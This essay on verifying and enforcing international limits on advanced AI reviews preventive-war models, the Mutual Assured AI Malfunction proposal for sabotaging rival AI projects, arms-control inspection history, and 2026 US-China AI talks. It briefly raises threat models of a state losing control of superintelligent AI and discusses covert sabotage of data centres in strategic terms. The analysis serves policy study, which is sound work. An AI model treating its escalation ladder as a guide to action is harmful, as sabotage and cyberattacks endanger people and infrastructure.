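Suppose also that a completed programme would harm the rival five times as much as carrying out an attack would. The rival is then willing to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20%. In equilibrium the state starts a programme one time in three, so a rival that has detected nothing puts the chance of a programme at exactly 20%. Four out of five attacks without evidence therefore hit a state that has no programme. If a completed programme would harm the rival 20 times as much as carrying out an attack, the share would be 19 out of 20.

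Better detection can prevent these attacks. If the rival detected 55% of programmes instead of 50%, a state would no longer benefit from running one, and the rival would have no reason to attack a state that appeared to be complying. Better inspection is therefore especially valuable near the detection rate at which states stop benefiting from cheating.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a nuclear programme that develops over time. One state invests in the programme, and another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without a deal, the observer waits and attacks only when success seems imminent, because many programmes stall and an early attack might start an unnecessary war. But chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out, so the model produces surprise proliferation, crises over suspected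 progress and possibly mistaken wars.

Waiting is riskier with AI because the final training run can be short. A government that waited for signs of a large training run on 1,000 hidden H100s might have less than two weeks to confirm them, decide and act. To act sooner, it would probably have to rely on weaker evidence, such as equipment purchases, which makes mistaken attacks more likely.

A deal could avoid the conflict, but in a separate theory of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that one is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. Late deals must offer more generous terms, even though the threat behind them is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one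 and continue its programme. For AI, this suggests that a state might keep a secret project going to improve its bargaining position, even if it would eventually give the project up.

Sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to attack may discourage one potential proliferator but encourage another, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of Bas and Coe's 2016 theory. For example, a government that trusts its intelligence may wait longer before attacking, which gives a programme it has misjudged more time to succeed.

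### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to deter AI projects by force is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, which is often credited with preventing nuclear war.

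Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival could either come to dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They conclude that states will disable such a project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this has little reason to start one. They believe this deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect, and that it needs no treaty as long as states all recognise these facts.

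The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, though the paper considers physical attacks probably unnecessary. The most severe responses are wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI.

Several conditions must hold for this deterrence to remain stable. Each side must know that the other is ready to act, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Projects must also stay vulnerable to attack. Building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper favours formal understandings not to build such defences, which it compares to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Data centres should be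 far from cities, in case someone attacks them. States must keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter. They must also be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

Inspections would help with this last task, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because states would break a treaty without verification or the threat of force. MAIM could therefore help enforce an inspection agreement as well as serve as an alternative to one.

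### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

MAIM depends on each side noticing the other's dangerous projects before they succeed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Observers can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model developed for considerably less money than comparable American ones. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence services to recognise, and they would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories with several sites each. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to copy it, so each side is likely to respond with more secrecy and perhaps disinformation.

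Observers could raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for superintelligence. In Arnold's examples, US intelligence might misread chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as such a bid, or it might miss a powerful new model design. If missing a real bid could mean permanent domination, a government has reason to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would still spy, misjudge each other and consider attacking, but without an agreed ladder of responses or any transparency. This is a good argument against an unmanaged race, but a less convincing one against an agreement that stops development earlier. It also leaves open how a government would detect a project that a rival had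 carefully hidden.

The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to disrupt what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give a rival enough time. Some of their critics think it might take only days or weeks. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so these are forecasts.

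### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four are that the state making the threat has the means to carry it out, that it has the will to do so, that the threatened penalty exceeds the gain from crossing the line, and that the other side responds to penalties and gains at all.

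According to the essay, the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has given the example of a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, but by that point there might be little time left to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

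MIRI also points to a circular argument. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten something else, such as the wider economy, until the other side agreed to inspections. MIRI calls this apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. It prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which others can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

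Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Rivals could clarify their expectations in regular talks, and early, mild sabotage would show that a state had gone too far.

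But a vague line works best for acts that the victim is certain to notice, such as a national blackout. A secret training run may leave no sign that another government recognises. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the kind of early, exact limits that the MIRI essay asks for. These limits would largely settle what counts as a violation, but governments would still have to find out whether one had happened.

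### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A nuclear power can be almost certain that its retaliation would devastate the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attacks on AI offer no such certainty, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere. A state that attacks an AI project also has to fear retaliation. In 2018, the US government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

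MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Progress slowed, but the author never saw it stop. The essay acknowledges the small sample, and such games mainly reflect what players and organisers believe about sabotage.

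Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, and because a state that fortifies its project despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions.

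Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a different objection in a RAND analysis that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. In the terms of the inspection models, such a violator risks little beyond the money it has spent. If the project costs a tenth of what success is worth, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time. One reply is that protecting the project is expensive, but the added expense is probably too small to deter a state seeking a prize as large as world dominance. A state that wanted to deter such a project would have to threaten something besides the project itself.

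The RAND analysis also describes threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" and warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger. An agreement could change it sooner, because a state that trained a prohibited model would be breaking a promise, but it would still matter whether other states believed the accusation that it had done so.

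### A site that nobody has found

Sabotage requires a known target. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, which may well be true of the largest ones, but smaller clusters can pass for ordinary commercial property. A state with 2,000 hidden H100s could therefore retain some AI capability that its rivals cannot destroy with missiles or cyberattacks, because they don't know where the chips are.

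Other governments can always reach what the state has declared, such as its lawful data centres, as well as its power stations and foreign trade. Threatening these over a hidden stock is deterrence by punishment, even if the weapons would be the same as for sabotage. MIRI notes that strategists often consider punishment less stable than denial and more likely to escalate, and it doubts that MAIM could deter without punishment.

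Threatening to punish a state by destroying its declared data centres is more useful than actually destroying them. Suppose a state has declared 500,000 H100-equivalents and hidden 2,000, or 0.4% of its total. If its rivals destroy everything it declared, the hidden chips still work, and the state has lost the assets that gave it a reason to be careful. To keep their leverage, the rivals would have to damage only some of the declared data centres and continue to threaten the rest.

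The threat also affects what states declare. A government that expects false accusations may declare as few chips as it can, because any chip it declares could become a target. The threat best deters countries with a large lawful AI industry, because they have the most to lose. A poor country with few data centres and a small hidden cluster has little AI hardware to lose, so other states would have to threaten something else it values.

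States can usually punish a violation even if they discover it years later. But if a hidden project had already given the violator a decisive advantage, nobody might be able to punish it. The threat of punishment is therefore less useful against the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent than against projects that would bring a moderate gain.

### How likely a suspect is to be guilty

If no site has been located, the case against a state rests on indirect evidence, such as unexplained power use or missing chips. Suppose 5% of states are cheating, and an indicator flags 80% of those that cheat and 10% of those that comply. Out of 1,000 states, it would flag 40 of the 50 that cheat and 95 of the 950 that comply, so only 40 of the 135 flagged states, or about 30%, would be cheating.

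The indicator is still informative, because it raises the chance of cheating from 5% to 30%. If it does not flag a state, the chance falls to about 1%. A second indicator of the same quality raises it much further if its errors are independent of the first one's:

| Chance of cheating before any evidence | After one indicator flags the state | After two independent indicators flag it |
|---|---|---|
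| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

Real indicators are rarely independent. An ordinary factory that uses a lot of power may also buy a lot of cooling equipment, so the second indicator would add little to the first. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which is largely a judgement about the other government. Two intelligence services with the same evidence could put the chance of cheating at 7% and 67% because one began by trusting that government and the other did not.

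A 30% chance that a state has a hidden programme is enough to justify questions, a visit or closer monitoring, since these do little harm to an innocent state. Whether it could justify an attack depends on the stakes. If an attack were certain to end any hidden programme, a government that weighed only its own expected losses would attack when the programme, if it existed, would do it more than 3.4 times as much harm as attacking would. If the attack had only a one-in-ten chance of hitting the right site, the programme would have to do 34 times as much harm.

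A government that believes a rival's AI could destroy it may put the harm even higher. If it judges that harm to be more than 20 times as bad as carrying out a fully effective attack, then by the same reasoning it should attack on the 5% estimate alone, before any indicator has flagged the state. The people who take the danger most seriously therefore find it hardest to promise to wait for evidence. Their best reason to wait is that an attack on a site they haven't located would probably fail and might start a war.

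Sometimes the evidence shows that a violation has happened but not who committed it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this problem for cyberattacks. A defender sees an imperfect signal of which of several potential attackers is responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less reason to fear retaliation. In an AI agreement, a state with a bad reputation might similarly draw suspicion away from other violators, because investigators would look at it first whenever chips went missing.

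### Assurance for states that comply

A threat of attack restrains a state only if the state expects to be safer by complying. With the indicator above, a complying state has a 10% chance of a false flag each year. If errors are independent across years, its chance of at least one false flag in ten years is 65%. If every flag led to an attack, compliance would offer very little safety. If an attack required two independent flags in the same year, the ten-year risk would fall to about 10%, but the chance of catching a violator in a given year would fall from 80% to 64%. States would probably have to accept a lower chance of catching violators to make compliance worthwhile.

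Even accurate inspections leave a complying state afraid. In Baliga and Sjöström's model the inspectors are never wrong, yet the weak state still arms, because the strong state cannot commit not to attack once it learns that the weak state is unarmed. Rivals would likewise learn from a clean inspection under an AI agreement that a state had nothing in reserve. They could then pressure it or attempt a breakout of their own. They could also find the exact locations of its declared data centres in the inspectors' records.

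Promises alone may not help much. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the strong state sends a message before the weak state decides whether to arm. Some opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, because both want the weak state to remain unarmed. The conciliatory message therefore reassures the weak state only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

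Limited but permanent restrictions might be more reassuring. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state is hostile. If the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state has less reason to start a preventive war. Permanent limits on chips could have a similar effect in an AI agreement. If a state could gain little by complying for a few years and then breaking out, its rivals would have less reason to treat its compliance as a trick.

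MIRI suggests research into combining threats with credible assurances, including a share in AI's benefits. A share would give a complying state something to lose, but it would not protect that state from a false accusation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not fully protect it either, because the Council would review an attack only afterwards. A complying state would be safer if the agreement specified how much evidence a state needs before attacking.

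A suspected state would also need a way to clear itself. No state can prove that it has no hidden chips anywhere on its territory, so even an innocent one cannot conclusively answer a general suspicion. If an accusation names a site, however, the state can answer it by opening that site to inspectors.

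## How much access states give inspectors

A state can clear itself of an accusation by opening the suspected site to inspectors, but they also see whatever else is there. A data centre that has trained no forbidden model may still run military programmes or hold a company's unreleased work, so even a government that has complied has to consider what a visit would reveal.

### What an inspection gives away

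Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because such access would help an enemy in a war or an arms race. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to arms control, even though both would gain by keeping the same balance of power without the expense of an arms race. They find fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by granting unrestricted access.

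Their model has one state that may arm and a rival that monitors it. In each period, the rival either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The first state decides whether to open itself to inspection, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment may fail and have to be repeated. The rival is more likely to detect the investment if the first state is open to inspection.

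An agreement then has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of a secret investment, λ is its chance of success, and G is how much more the state would get from success than from punishment. The rival detects an unsuccessful investment with probability τ. S is what the state and its rival together save by keeping the agreement, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered. The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating.

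The second requirement is security. If the disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, it can be written as

1 + δW + R ≤ T,

where T is the total value of lasting peace and R is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. W is what the rival could get by attacking or outarming a state while it is open to inspection. If inspections teach the rival so much that W becomes too large, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the agreement.

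Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 in total, δ is 0.9, and a conflict would leave each side with 4.5. A secret programme costs 0.045 per period and has a 20% chance of success, after which the state can claim 9 of the 10. With these invented numbers, the agreement works only if the rival detects at least 81% of investments and what it learns from inspections raises its payoff from a conflict to no more than 4.65. Inspections that detect 85% of investments and add only 0.05 to that payoff meet both conditions. If the same access adds 0.5, the agreement fails, and with much less access inspectors would detect too few investments.

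Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that enough access makes detection certain. The assumption is reasonable for missiles, but inspectors with unlimited access could still overlook a copied AI model on a disk. A state might then reveal military secrets without fully reassuring anyone.

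Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore common enough to matter, though the figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because states could quickly convert civilian aircraft factories and call up conscripts. Allied supervisors in defeated Germany had shown that such inspections worked. But Britain refused to be inspected, partly because inspections would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The First Lord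 of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt that Britain could defend it.

A state that refuses inspection may therefore be hiding weakness rather than a violation. A government might keep inspectors out for the same reason if its AI industry is further behind than its rivals believe.

### Technologies that are easier to inspect

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what AI verification can learn from arms control, draws on two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces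 and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more a close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles in silos: the superpowers agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Large warships: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
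| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: many states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology: states agreed a weapons ban without a standing inspectorate |

The combination in the bottom right corner is the least favourable, and states have rarely managed to limit technologies that have it. Drones and cyber weapons have the same two problems as biotechnology.

Daley places large AI computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. Like missile silos, they are large and visible, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cluster's position in the table therefore depends on what inspectors need to know. It resembles a warship if they only have to count the chips in a declared building, but is closer to a biotechnology plant if they have to establish what the chips are computing.

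The terms of an agreement can make inspection easier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits all large training runs regardless of their purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it might have harmed their economies too much. A ban on large training runs would do less economic harm at first, because companies could continue to use existing models. Inspectors would still need some information about what the chips were doing.

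Access is also less risky where there are few other secrets nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants that work slowly, but checking the weapons ban might take them to many military bases, where they would see much else. A state could likewise keep military work out of the data centres it opens to inspectors. But it would then need separate military data centres, and if the agreement exempted them, they would be an obvious place for forbidden work.

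### Inspections in past treaties

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

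Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If the violator needed five tests in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 20% with three inspections and 42% with seven. To deter the five tests, the penalty would have to exceed about four times the violator's gain with three inspections and 1.4 times with seven. The difference between three and seven was therefore worth arguing about, although neither could be relied on to catch a lone test. Real inspectors would do better than these odds by visiting the most suspicious sites first.

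New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors visited only declared facilities, so they could check what a state had reported but could not search the country for hidden warheads. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, as *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts. When the treaty expired in February 2026, inspections had taken place during only about nine of its fifteen years.

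An AI agreement could lose its inspectors in the same way. New chips could then go uncounted, and each month other states would become less certain how large any hidden stock was. They would still have their own satellites, sensors and intelligence (known as national technical means), but these are more useful for monitoring missile silos than small data centres.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing system of inspections. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the factory around it may contain valuable commercial processes. Negotiations on an inspection protocol failed partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union, which had helped create the convention, secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

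The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors much stronger rights than the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own soil. The convention's inspectors routinely visit declared plants, and any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

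Yet in the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even after several had accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons. Members may have held back because a request turns a private suspicion into a public accusation and may expose the intelligence behind it, and because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, because a potential violator can't be sure that nobody will use it. But the threat becomes less convincing the longer the right goes unused, and without challenge inspections, members learn little about how much a state would let inspectors see.

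### Why better monitoring might make agreement harder

Satellites and automated analysis can detect violations without sending people into sensitive buildings. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, extends this argument to AI.

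Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Both could continue developing AI, but neither could carry out a large run in secret. Laboratories and data centre operators would produce tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

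Even this modest agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected one would have little reason to give warning. Daley assumes that both want an agreement and asks how verification could still prevent one:

1. To check a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. This can also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.
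2. The inspected state therefore restricts the data, and the other side remains unsure whether it is complying.
3. Better analysis makes the restricted data more informative, but also reveals more secrets. Patterns in chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring and power consumption. Since a rival can store the data and analyse it again with future AI systems, the inspected state has to assume the worst.
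4. Opponents of the agreement at home point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage and leads back to the first step.

For the last step, Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test ban debate, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build such a cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects similar disputes about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and how they should count a run spread over several sites.

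AI may also develop in ways that weaken the agreement. Better algorithms erode any limit on compute, and some systems improve without a new training run when they use more compute to answer a question. Either change would give governments a reason to reconsider what inspectors need to see.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test what a rival could learn from repeated queries and from combining the results with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this does not show a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

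Daley also wants experts to test sceptics' claims before politicians argue about them and negotiating positions harden. The experts would agree on possible evasion methods in advance, disclose their funding, repeat each other's experiments and publish ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted would handle sensitive work and release only its conclusions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that governments later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, but AI is changing too quickly for that pace. Daley therefore proposes short cycles of testing, which could begin as unofficial or parallel national exercises.

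Finally, the agreement should include monitoring during training, rapid challenges and penalties that increase in steps, so that other states have time to respond. Daley says these measures would slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

### Whether the loop must occur

Daley presents a mechanism and some historical parallels but doesn't measure how strong each step is. For example, suppose an agreement needs a 50% chance of detection, which inspectors can reach with 50% of full access. The inspected state will tolerate up to 60% access, so any level between 50% and 60% works. New software then makes the same data more informative, and inspectors need only 40% of full access.

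If the software reveals no additional secrets, the range of acceptable access widens to between 40% and 60%. If it also doubles what a rival can learn from the same data, the inspected state will tolerate only 30%, and agreement becomes impossible because inspectors need at least 40%. Domestic politics can also prevent agreement, even without extra leakage. If critics raise the required chance of detection from 50% to 80%, inspectors need 64% of full access, which is more than the 60% the state will tolerate. Better monitoring is therefore harmful only if the leakage or the demand for certainty grows quickly enough.

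During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side monitor the other's missiles without asking for inspector access that the other would refuse.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a better test because it did need inspectors, since it banned small, mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American factories.

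In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the system good enough. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their military objected to inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The remaining uncertainty did not lead to ever greater demands for access.

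The INF case shows that the loop can be avoided, though this may be harder with AI. A sensor at a factory gate can detect a missile, but a forbidden training run may use the same chips as permitted work. Daley also warns that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. States that expect AI to bring lasting dominance might not accept either.

The two accounts also differ about domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is controversial at home only because inspectors usually can't satisfy sceptics without exposing secrets. If so, a system that leaked very little would remove much of the opposition. Daley expects opponents to use whatever uncertainty remains, so they would probably find another objection. The change in Soviet thinking before the INF Treaty suggests a third possibility, that some claims about security protect the institutions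 that make them. Governments could then make an agreement easier to reach by questioning their own officials more closely.

Better intelligence may make inspections less risky for the country being inspected. If a rival already knows from satellites and spies where a country's data centres are and how much power they use, a visit gives away less. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could also help by inspecting sites and reporting only whether a state complied, provided that neither side had infiltrated it. They also suggest that open societies should find it easier to make agreements with each other, because journalists and public records already reveal much of what inspectors would see. Openness is unlikely to help China and the United States much, since China is far less open.

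Two reports are more optimistic than Daley about AI verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that states managed in nuclear arms control. States would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing private information, and an initial verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will existed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that research and policy work now can reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement. One scheme it describes would combine special verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified site for privacy-preserving computation.

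These forecasts are about monitoring systems that no state has yet used on another, and they mostly concern declared data centres, where both sides can agree in advance what a device will record. Limiting what inspectors learn is much harder when they search a military base for undeclared chips, because they have to look around to establish that there are none. Daley's remedies could therefore make routine monitoring acceptable while leaving the search for a residual capability almost as contentious as before.

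### What Washington and Beijing accepted in 2026

The US and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 discussing AI without agreeing to any inspections. After a May summit in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, Washington had not issued a parallel statement when the article appeared.

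Washington made its own announcement after Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the aim as a move from opacity towards transparency, according to War on the Rocks. The Chinese summary referred to exchanging views, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

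An incident channel reveals only what a government chooses to report, so it avoids the trade-off between transparency and security but is of little use for finding hidden chips. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a crisis hotline while failing to agree on test ban inspections. The hotline later helped prevent misunderstandings, and an incident channel could do the same if an AI system caused damage across a border.

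Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue planned in September had met by then.

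The two leaders' Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to verify. An inspector who examines a weapon cannot easily tell whether a human will make the decision to use it, and a software update could change the answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* identifies detailed regulation of AI in weapons as an area where verification faces severe political obstacles.

Trump's comments about regulation were inconsistent. In his speech to the summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, quotes him as saying "robust regulation" instead. In the first wording, he rejects international rules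 in particular, while in the second he rejects strict rules of any kind.

After the summit, however, Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but ruled out regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks leave room for some agreement, but they do not commit either government to admitting inspectors.

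Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China would have good reason to fear that data about its chips would help Washington tighten the restrictions, because the inventory that inspectors need to verify a limit would also show which chips China lacks and which suppliers it depends on.

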